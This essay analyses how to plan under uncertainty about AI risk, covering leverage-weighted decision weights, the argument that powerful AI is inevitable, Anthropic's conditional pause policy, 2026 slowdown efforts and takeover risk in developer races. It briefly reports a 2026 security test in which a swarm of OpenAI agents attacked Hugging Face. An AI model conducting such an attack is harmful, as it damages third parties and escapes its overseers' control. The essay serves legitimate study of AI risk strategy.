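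The planner has to multiply within each world before she adds across worlds. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates why with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but a person has less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. A coin toss decides which one goes into a closed box. An hour's work on the puzzle in the box is worth less than a dollar, because the large prize never comes with the high chance of success. Multiplying the average prize of $500.50 by the average chance of success, about 50%, wrongly gives about $250. (The post gives ten times these sums by mistake.)

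Leverage can also be negative. Suppose a drastic gamble would raise the chance of success from 2% to 10% in world C, the nearly hopeless one, but lower it from 98% to 90% in world A, which is safe by default, and from 50% to 48% in world B, which is contested. The gain in C is 0.40 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points. The losses are 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 points in A and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points in B, so the gamble makes things slightly worse overall, though a planner who thought only about C would take it. In a discussion of *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, a commenter warned about such "plays for variance" among people who are too sure that AI will arrive soon.

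### Why leverage is often greatest at even odds

A common shortcut for estimating leverage assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in every world. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 98% means odds of 49. The logarithm of the odds is called the log odds:

x = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to x. Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is S-shaped: almost flat near 0%, steep in the middle and almost flat again near 100%. Its slope is

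dp/dx = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = p(1 − p).

A small addition to the log odds therefore raises the probability of success, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This product peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is 0.0196 when p is 2% or 98%. If a grant improves the odds by 10% in every world, it raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.4% in B, but only from 98% to 98.2% in A and from 2% to 2.2% in C.

| World | Credence | Leverage, p(1 − p) | Credence × leverage | Decision weight |
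|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe by default | 35% | 0.0196 | 0.0069 | 9% |
| B, contested | 25% | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 81% |
| C, nearly hopeless | 40% | 0.0196 | 0.0078 | 10% |

The planner gets the last column by dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.0772. World B, the least probable of the three, has about four-fifths of the decision weight. When she compares two grants of this kind, she should mostly ask what each would do in B.

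*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, applies the curve to a doomed project. Amber has invested in a company building trading drones, but its leader doesn't take security seriously. She hopes some advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, answers that good advice might improve the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against. This fivefold improvement in the odds adds only 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

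The dialogue gives no data showing that real projects follow this curve, but the idea is plausible. Repairing one fault rarely saves a project that has many serious ones, and a project with almost none has little left to repair.

The p(1 − p) rule applies only to small improvements. If an action multiplied the odds by 100 in every world, the chance of success would rise from 2% to 67% in C and from 50% to 99% in B. World C would then account for about two-thirds of the total gain. This limit matters for a government considering a worldwide treaty, though a small foundation can reasonably ignore it.

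The planner would also go wrong if she applied the rule to her overall 47.6% chance of success. She would get a leverage of 0.249, more than three times the correct total of 0.077. Most of her uncertainty is about which world she is in, and a grant that improves the odds within each world doesn't affect which world that is.

### Assuming success or assuming failure

Some people choose which worlds to plan for by assuming that things will go well and asking what the world would then be like. Jeffrey Ladish (2023), who works on AI safety, considered this approach in *When you plan according to your AI timelines...*, a January post on the online forum LessWrong. He gave a 70% chance that AGI, by which he meant AI with much more power over the world than human civilisation has, would arrive within 20 years. But he thought that in most worlds where people succeed in aligning AGI, they do so largely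 because they bought time, for example by agreeing to hold off building it, or by aligning a more limited system and using it to negotiate a delay. He therefore planned his strategy around the median arrival date given success, which he roughly estimated at 30 years away.

One commenter on the post objected that assuming success is arbitrary, because a planner could just as well assume failure, reasoning that those worlds need her work. They proposed weighting each possible year of AGI's arrival by probability times leverage, where leverage is P(doom) − P(doom)². This is the p(1 − p) rule again, because the formula gives the same result whether p is the chance of failure or of success.

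The three rules give the planner very different weights:

| World | Credence | Decision weight | Probability given success | Probability given failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe by default | 35% | 9% | 72% | 1% |
| B, contested | 25% | 81% | 26% | 24% |
| C, nearly hopeless | 40% | 10% | 2% | 75% |

Assuming success multiplies each credence by p, which favours the world that least needs her help. Assuming failure multiplies it by 1 − p, which favours the world where her help is least likely to be enough. Both columns show which world she would conclude she had been in if she later learned how things had ended. A doctor with one free hour faces a similar choice. Most of the patients who will recover have minor injuries, and many of those who will die are beyond treatment. The doctor should spend the hour on patients whose survival depends on it, who may be few in both groups.

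Jackson Wagner made this point in a comment on Ladish's post. He recommended concentrating on marginal futures, in which humanity barely solves alignment or barely reaches a necessary agreement. He compared them to a close election, where each vote matters more.

The commenter's formula can overstate leverage, however, because it treats all worlds with the same arrival year alike. Suppose that if AGI arrives in 2035, half the possible worlds have a 98% chance of success and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is 50%, so the formula gives a leverage of 0.25, but the leverage in each world is only 0.0196. The year 2035 would get almost 13 times the weight it should. A planner can avoid this by separating the easy worlds from the hard ones before applying the formula.

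Ladish's use of medians is a separate problem. Yonatan Cale replied that a 10% chance of a very lethal pandemic is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome, even though the median outcome is mild. In a 2026 discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a commenter complained of often hearing good reasoners treat the median as the whole estimate. If the planner lines up her worlds from easiest to hardest, the median happens to fall in B. If she moved 20 points of credence from C to A, the median would fall in A, but B would still have 81% of the decision weight.

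### When success takes an unknown amount of effort

The p(1 − p) rule depends on effort adding equally to the log odds in every world. A more general model starts from how much effort a problem requires. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumed that people solve each problem once their total effort reaches a threshold D, and get nothing before that. The planner doesn't know D, so she spreads her credence over its possible values.

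If total effort will reach z by the time people need the solution, the chance of success is the probability that D is at most z. A little more effort helps only if D is just above z. Leverage is therefore the probability density of D at z, or how concentrated credence is around that level of effort.

If the planner can't even guess the order of magnitude of D, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude in some plausible range as equally likely. For a range from x to y, this gives:

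Chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Gain from one more unit of effort = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. If people put in 1,000, the chance of success is 25%, and if they put in 100,000, it is 75%. The p(1 − p) rule gives both cases the same weight. But in the threshold model, one more researcher-year adds 100 times as much to the chance of success at 1,000 as at 100,000. Doubling the effort adds 7.5 percentage points in both cases, but takes 100 times as many researcher-years in the second.

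Ranges this wide are reasonable for problems like alignment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares alignment with earlier problems and puts the work behind the Apollo Moon landings at more than three million person-years. According to an AI-generated estimate in the post, mathematicians have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Nobody knows how much more work it will take.

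Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty reduces the leverage of extra work on it. Suppose the world will spend 1,000 researcher-years on a problem. If a planner thinks it will take between 500 and 2,000, the chance of success is 50%, and 10% more effort adds 6.9 percentage points. If she thinks it could take anything from 10 to 100,000, the chance is still 50%, but 10% more effort adds only one point. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that people who rely on a single best guess of the difficulty will overestimate their chance of making the difference. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", in which a person can think it very unlikely that her work will decide the outcome and still think the small chance well worth the effort.

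The p(1 − p) rule is a special case of the threshold model. It holds if the planner's credence about D follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution on a logarithmic scale of effort, with the same spread in every world. The decision weights are then 9%, 81% and 10%, as before. With a normal distribution, they become 12%, 73% and 14%. But if her credence about D is flat across equally wide ranges on that scale in the three worlds, a 1% increase in effort is equally useful in each, and the decision weights match her credences in the worlds, at 35%, 25% and 40%.

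Whether world B dominates therefore depends on the shape of the planner's uncertainty in A and C. Cotton-Barratt recommends the flat shape only as an approximation for the middle of the range, and it is least reliable at the edges, where chances of 2% and 98% lie. The planner should still ask what she means by 2%. If she means that the necessary effort is almost certainly far out of reach, C deserves little weight. If she means that people have only just begun to do enough work to have any chance, and that each further doubling would help, C could matter as much as B.

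She should also ask how much work others are doing. In the threshold model, leverage is inversely proportional to the effort others will spend anyway, but it depends only on the logarithm of how hard the problem might be. For example, if the worst case requires 10,000 times the work done so far instead of 100 times, extra work is half as valuable. In a 2014 follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt concluded that the logarithmic term can rarely change the result by much more than a factor of ten. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, or that clearly can't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars. Kwa (2023), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, similarly argues that calling one problem 100 times more tractable than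 another is an unusually strong claim.

If almost nobody prepares for world C, the planner's grant might move the log odds of success further there than in B. The grant would have to move them eight times as far for C to get the same decision weight as B, which is possible in a neglected field. If the chance of success in C were one in a million, as in Coral's example, rather than 2%, the grant would have to move them about 156,000 times as far. A planner who calls a world hopeless should therefore say whether she means 2% or one in a million.

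The model leaves out some things that matter for AI risk. For instance, a partial solution to alignment might still prevent some disasters, and the planner can't be sure how much work other people will do.

### Actions that change which world is real

The formula for decision weights treats the planner's credences as fixed. This is correct if no available action can affect which world is real. She can't change how difficult alignment is, but she may be able to change how fast companies and countries race to build AI, and world C includes both problems.

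Suppose the speed of the race is the obstacle in 15 of C's 40 percentage points of probability. A campaign for an international agreement has a 10% chance of slowing the race enough to turn such a world into a contested one, where the chance of success is 50% instead of 2%. The campaign adds 0.15 × 0.10 × 48 = 0.72 percentage points to the overall chance of success. The grant that improves the odds by 10% in every world adds 0.74 points, so the two are about equally good. Yet all of the campaign's benefit comes from C, which had only 10% of the decision weight in the table.

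The planner can handle this by replacing P(w) with P(w | a), the probability of each world if she takes the action. It is usually easier to sort worlds by features that none of her actions can change and treat everything else as part of the result. She would then split C into a part where alignment is too hard and a part where the race is too fast, and estimate the campaign's effect in each.

Ladish was right to think about buying time. Imagining success is a good way to discover ways to succeed, but it doesn't determine how much weight each world should get. If most successful worlds have 30 years only because people worked to get them, a person who plans on having 30 years may neglect that work. Ladish recognised this and concluded that efforts to buy time were still urgent.

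### Different actions and different people

Which futures are marginal depends on the strategy under consideration and on what other people do, as another commenter in the LessWrong thread replied to Wagner. A planner therefore can't identify the marginal world once and use it for every decision. For example, the planner's technical grant has most of its effect in B, and the campaign has all of its effect in C.

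World A matters most for work that would improve the future after people have avoided a takeover, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought calls this trajectory impact and calculates its value as the improvement times the probability of avoiding a takeover. If the improvement is equally large in every world, the correct weight is credence times p. The planner's weights are then 72%, 26% and 2%, the same as if she had assumed success. Assuming success was the wrong rule for reducing takeover risk, but it is correct here because this work has no value unless people keep control. For preparations that would help only after people had lost control, she should use the weights given failure.

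Leverage also depends on the resource being used. Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately may have the most influence if advanced AI arrives soon, while donors may have more if it arrives later, because new projects need time before they can use large sums. A donation's leverage also depends on how other funders react. If the planner gives €100,000 and another foundation responds by moving €60,000 elsewhere, the field gains only €40,000. Her grant could also attract new donors, which would increase its leverage.

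Two people who agree on every probability may therefore reasonably prepare for different worlds. A commenter in the thread pointed out that their plans can conflict. For example, one person might work closely with AI companies to make their next systems safer while another campaigns to shut the companies down. The commenter also warned that people may adjust their estimates of leverage to reach comfortable conclusions. This is a real danger because leverage is even harder to check than a forecast. The planner can guard against it by writing down her estimates before she looks at which grant they favour.

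### Retirement savings and other personal plans

Wagner limited his advice to altruistic work and said that choices about having children or saving for retirement follow a different logic. Ladish also separated personal plans from altruistic work. He planned what he wanted to do before he died around his expected lifespan in his median world, without assuming success.

For personal choices, each world's weight is still credence times leverage, but leverage now means the choice's effect on one person's life. Suppose the planner expects the outcome of AI to become clear before she retires, and that her savings will be worthless if people lose control and keep their normal value otherwise. When she compares two pension funds, only the worlds where she lives to use the money matter, so she should use the weights given success. When she chooses between saving and spending, the worlds where people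 lose control also matter, because she would have enjoyed spending the money before that happened. Her 47.6% chance of success would make each euro in her pension worth about half as much as it would be without AI risk, which is a reason to save less but not to stop saving.

### Decision weights as forecasts

World B has 81% of the planner's decision weight for the technical grant, but she thinks it has only a 25% chance of being the real world. The two numbers are easy to confuse because decision weights and probabilities both add up to 100% across the worlds. If she tells a colleague that her foundation plans mainly for a contested future, the colleague may conclude that she expects one.

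The confusion can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the colleague mistakes 9%, 81% and 10% for the planner's credences and multiplies them by leverage again. Counting leverage twice raises B's share to 98%, and A and C almost disappear from the analysis. A foundation can prevent this mistake by publishing its credences and leverage estimates in separate columns.

Cotton-Barratt saw a similar danger in 2015 in work on scenarios where AI arrives early, which he then thought worth doing even if early arrival was unlikely. If a lot of this work convinced the public that AI was coming soon and it didn't come, the field would look foolish and might find it harder to get attention for the more likely later dates. He also noted that people dislike spending years on preparations that will probably look wasted. Preparing for something with a 1% chance will look wasted 99% of the time, even when it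 was a good decision.

The AI Futures Project published a recommended course of action called Plan A in July 2026. Many readers had taken the group's *AI 2027* as a prediction of a date. *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a road map and a wish list, not another prediction. A person can support Plan A because of how much it would improve the outcome, even if they think governments are unlikely to adopt it.

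## When an outcome counts as unavoidable

Someone who thinks governments are unlikely to adopt a plan may go on to make the much stronger claim that catastrophe, or the arrival of powerful AI, is unavoidable. A planner who believes this about a possible world should give that world no decision weight.

### Unavoidable for whom, and when

An outcome is unavoidable for an agent at a given time if no action still open to that agent would noticeably change the outcome's probability. For example, if a gale is due at noon, a fishing skipper can avoid it at dawn by staying in port. If she is 40 miles out at half past eleven, it has become unavoidable for her, though a skipper with a faster boat might still escape it.

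The definition concerns differences between probabilities, not how high they are. An untreated infection may be 95% likely to kill a patient who could easily avoid death by taking antibiotics. A coin toss has only a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody who bets on it can change that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some people imagine building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks instead that the choices of developers and societies determine how large the risk is.

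World C, the nearly hopeless world in the invented example, has a 98% chance of failure. Failure there is not certain, and it is unavoidable for the planner only if no grant she could make would change that chance.

An outcome can also be settled in advance without being unavoidable. Perhaps existing facts already determine whether people will solve alignment in time, but those facts include how hard particular people will work, so their work is still one of the causes of the result. Someone who says that no amount of luck could now save the world, but who keeps working to save it, can test her view by asking whether losing a month of work to flu would matter. If it would, the outcome is less fixed than she says. If no luck over the next year could change the outcome, then the lost month couldn't either, and she would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

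Some outcomes are unavoidable for a person acting alone but avoidable if people act together. For example, a village can build a sea wall that no single villager could. Other outcomes happen only because people expect them. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors think it will, because each rushes to withdraw money before the others do.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He also describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". These statements are consistent, because powerful AI could arrive without doom. But the belief that powerful AI is inevitable could also be self-fulfilling, if each company builds it because it expects the others to.

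### A small chance of being decisive

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. If a fifth person is ready to take my place, my joining saves nobody, and I should go and save ten other people elsewhere. If nobody can replace me, I should join the other three even if I could save fifty people on my own. In both cases I should compare what happens with me and without me. If I instead credited myself with 25 of the hundred lives, I would wrongly join in the first case and go elsewhere in the second.

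People seldom know whether they are the fourth rescuer or the fifth, and Parfit illustrates this with voting. He assumed that a vote cast in a large, closely contested state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit per person, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden on the voter of going to the polls. Parfit accepted that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but held that a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people.

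The voting calculation depends on the election being close. Suppose an AI company's board has promised to delay a risky project if at least 501 of its 1,001 engineers sign a petition. One engineer's signature decides the matter only if exactly 500 of her colleagues sign. If each colleague independently has a 50% chance of signing, the chance that her signature is decisive is 2.5%. If each has a 40% chance of signing, it falls to about one in 29 billion.

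But she would need to be extremely sure of that 40%. If she thinks support could be anywhere between 30% and 50%, the average is still 40%, yet her chance of being decisive rises to about one in 400. People who say their contribution can't matter often treat a best guess about everyone else as if it were exact.

A tiny chance doesn't justify acting if the person knows that the threshold is out of reach or that others have already passed it, or if the action is about as likely to do harm as good. For example, high stakes don't give an engineer a reason to sign if the signature is just as likely to provoke the board into speeding up.

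### When similar people choose alike

Some decision theorists think a person's choice can matter beyond its direct effects. Suppose 50 of the engineer's colleagues think so much like her that they will make the same decision she does. If she treats her choice as settling all 51 signatures, her chance of being decisive rises from one in 400 to about one in eight.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this way of thinking superrationality and tested it on 20 friends in 1983. Each friend chose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect in pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while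 the 14 who defected earned $43 each.

The main objection is that the engineer's choice is only evidence about her colleagues' choices and doesn't cause them, so refusing to sign won't change their minds. Defenders answer that she can't coherently imagine her own decision changing while theirs stay the same, just as she can't coherently imagine two identical calculators giving different answers to the same sum.

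That reply is strongest for exact copies, such as two instances of the same computer program, and much weaker for people, as Hofstadter's friends showed. But rival AI companies face similar pressures and often reason alike, so a company that decides to race because it expects the others to should at least expect them to be reasoning the same way about it. Someone who rejects superrationality can still influence others by ordinary means, such as signing first and in public.

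### The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI systems while warning that such systems could cause a catastrophe. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 justifies this with a conditional: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. To get from there to the conclusion that careful developers should build it, one needs four premises:

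- Others will build powerful AI about as soon, whatever the careful developer does.
- A careful developer among the leaders makes the result safer.
- Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
- It will stay careful under competition, and will stop if it can't continue safely.

On whether others will build advanced AI, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". That is good advice for outcomes we can't influence, such as the weather, but less clearly so for the pace of AI, because a leading company is one of the few agents that set it.

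Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first bears on whether others would build it anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the point about authoritarian states seems to be an objection to America or Anthropic pausing without China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large and that the United States has other ways of holding China back.

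Much of this disagreement is about whom an action is "infeasible" for. Anthropic can't stop the rest of the industry, but the American and Chinese governments together probably could, although neither has tried.

The premise also includes timing ("about as soon"), which matters by Amodei's own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. Even if someone will certainly build powerful AI one day, building it that soon may still be avoidable.

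Anthropic's case that its presence makes AI safer rests partly on research. In 2023 it argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The case also rests on what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI did follow Anthropic in September 2026 by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz praises that promise but says neither company has given evaluators the full access the promise implied. He also thinks Anthropic's own standard, the one competitors would be copying, is far too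 low.

The effect on speed is harder to judge. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can start a race to the top without leading. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and put safety research before a public release. It said it began deploying models once the gap between its models and publicly available systems had narrowed.

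Suppose someone asks the planner to invest in a careful new AI company. She thinks its research and example would raise the chance of success in world B, the contested one, from 50% to 54%. She also thinks the extra competition might turn B into a world where the chance of success is only 2%. A one in 13 chance of that happening cancels the four-point gain, since (12/13) × 54% + (1/13) × 2% = 50%. Nobody can measure such a chance to within a few percentage points, so supporters and opponents of the investment can each choose an estimate that favors their side.

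A company may say that its contribution to the race does no harm because someone else would have made the same advances. It should then ask whether someone else would also have done its safety research, since a benefit can be replaceable too, like the help of Parfit's fifth rescuer when four are enough. If the company assumes without evidence that only the harm would have happened anyway, almost any project will look good.

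### How Anthropic made pausing depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, is the best evidence on whether the company will stay careful under competition. The original commitment required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

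Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made delay conditional. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

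The new commitments apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The first three rows of this table summarise the commitments, and the last row follows from what the policy leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
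| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level have contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Close competitors with weak safeguards, or too little evidence to tell | No promise to delay |

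The last row describes the world that the inevitability argument assumes, in which less careful rivals are close behind. Anthropic's promise to pause is therefore weakest in the situation where it has the most reason to be in the race. The standard of evidence also matters, because competitors keep their plans secret and Anthropic will often be unable to show that either of the first two situations applies.

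Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that many people reasonably thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous capability could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

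If all the leading companies made Anthropic's conditional promise and could see one another's safeguards, each might have to delay until it matched the rest. If they couldn't see them, none would have to delay, and each could truthfully blame the others.

Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be built safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. A promise to stop is hard to rely on without a stated test for when it applies.

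### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Calls for a pause in AI development go back at least to a 2023 open letter. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

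Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had already called for preparations to slow development if necessary. By August, as Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, people were debating when a slowdown would be wise and whether to prepare for one at all. Preparing for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to it, so the letter is evidence of concern but only weak evidence that companies would accept what they would lose by slowing down.

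In September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This matters for the self-fulfilling kind of inevitability, because none of the four could keep assuming that the other three would refuse even to discuss slowing down. But a laboratory can easily endorse a slower pace without actually slowing down.

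In November, Anthropic took the more costly step of postponing its next flagship model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it in research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

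The six-week delay shows that a leading company can voluntarily postpone a major project, even 11 days after its shares began trading. Competitors could keep working, so the delay isn't evidence that the field slowed down. Six weeks is also only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would apply to every frontier company. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later models, except for safety work. Another would let regulators block the training or release of models that exceed set capability levels but lack matching safeguards.

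Governments have so far done little about the speed of AI development. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in September, but it is voluntary and deals largely with audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of these steps limits how fast a company may go. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He and President Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from their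 talks included this.

The American position could change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. AP expects this to be difficult, because Congress moves slowly and Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

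As of early December 2026, governments and companies have not seriously tried to slow the whole field, so nobody has shown whether they can. The planner gave her campaign for an international agreement a 10% chance of slowing the race. The events are a reason not to cut that figure to zero, but they don't justify raising it much until a government limits speed by law or several companies delay together.

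### Losing a race safely

The inevitability argument is usually about a developer that might lead. But a developer that is certain to lose may still be able to help avoid the danger to everyone. Suppose two developers are racing to build superintelligent AI, and the leader cuts corners because the other is close behind. If the one behind stops, and the leader can see that it has stopped, the leader can spend more time on safety without losing its lead.

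Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 30% if the leader keeps racing and 20% if it slows down, and that the laggard would have a 25% chance of persuading the leader to slow down by stopping. Stopping then cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points on average. If the laggard has no chance of winning and would rather lose the race than see a takeover, any reduction in the risk is a gain, even if the laggard thinks the risk is low and the leader probably won't respond.

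In practice the laggard will probably think it has some chance, *w*, of overtaking. Let it value its own victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at *v*, and a takeover at 0, and assume that the risk is the same whoever wins. Continuing is worth 0.7 × [w + (1 − w)v] and stopping is worth 0.725v. Stopping is better if

0.025v > 0.7w(1 − v).

If the laggard thinks its rival's victory would be 80% as good as its own, it should stop unless its chance of overtaking is above about 14%. If it thinks the rival's victory would be only 20% as good, it should continue even with a 1% chance. A leader that wants its competitors to stop therefore has a reason to show that it would treat them well after winning.

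The leader also has to be confident that it would notice if the laggard started again, and that it could then stay ahead. If a new method let the laggard overtake it during the pause, slowing down would have been a mistake from the leader's point of view. The laggard can reassure the leader by accepting inspections of its data centres or limits on its chip supply.

The case for stopping is weaker if coming second is still valuable. When progress is gradual, a slightly inferior system can still earn money and help defend against dangerous ones. The case is also harder to make when there are many developers, because the leader may keep racing until every close competitor has stopped. Each trailing developer then has to estimate the chance that its own decision to stop is the last one needed, as the engineer does with her signature.

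## Planning when success looks very unlikely

A developer that is behind in the race to build AI can still hope for a good outcome if a careful rival wins. People who expect humanity as a whole to lose control of AI don't have that fallback. They think the real world is almost certainly like world C in the invented example, the nearly hopeless one where more work seems to change almost nothing. One way to keep planning is to look for an unlikely condition under which humanity could still succeed, and then act as if it held.

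### Playing to one's outs

In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player of Magic: The Gathering will lose on her opponent's next turn unless she draws one of the two fireball spells among the 40 cards left in her deck. She can use her resources on a defence too weak to save her, or keep them so that she can cast a fireball if she draws one. She should keep them, even though the chance of drawing a fireball is only 5%, because in the other 95% of cases she loses whatever she does.

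Her reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- She will lose unless X happens (here, she draws a fireball).
- If X doesn't happen, her choice makes no difference.
- She should therefore choose as if X will happen.

This follows from the formula for decision weights. If her choice has no leverage without X, the difference in value between two options is

V(a) − V(b) = P(X) × [V(a, X) − V(b, X)].

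The probability of X changes how much better one option is, but not which option is better, so she should make the same choice if her chance is 0.5%. The probability matters when her choice also affects something else. If playing on means missing the last train home, a 5% chance of winning may be worth it and a 0.5% chance may not.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Ladish recommended this attitude to people working on AI risk. He was replying to Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April that year. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and that people should now try to help it die with slightly more dignity, by which he meant improving its odds of survival, however poor they were. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of this on other occasions, though some readers took the post for an April Fool's joke.

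Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were proposing the same strategy and disagreed only about the attitude. He thought "dying with dignity" suggested a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred the attitude of a good Magic player, who knows she will lose most games from a bad position but stays alert and keeps trying to win until the game is over. Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. This is a single anecdote, and Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was or how many people his own phrase would help.

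He also warned that the real world is much more complicated than a card game, so people can't just wait for a particular card. They may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment methods, exceptional researchers or agreements that would buy time. He admitted he knew of no outs himself and was working on things an out would probably require.

This kind of work can make sense even if the rest of a plan will probably fail. Suppose every successful plan needs four independent things to go right, each with a 30% chance. The chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. Someone who raises one of them to 40% raises the overall chance to 1.08%, and she doesn't have to pretend that the other three will go well. But her contribution has to be necessary for every successful plan, not only for the one she prefers.

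### Outs that nobody has listed

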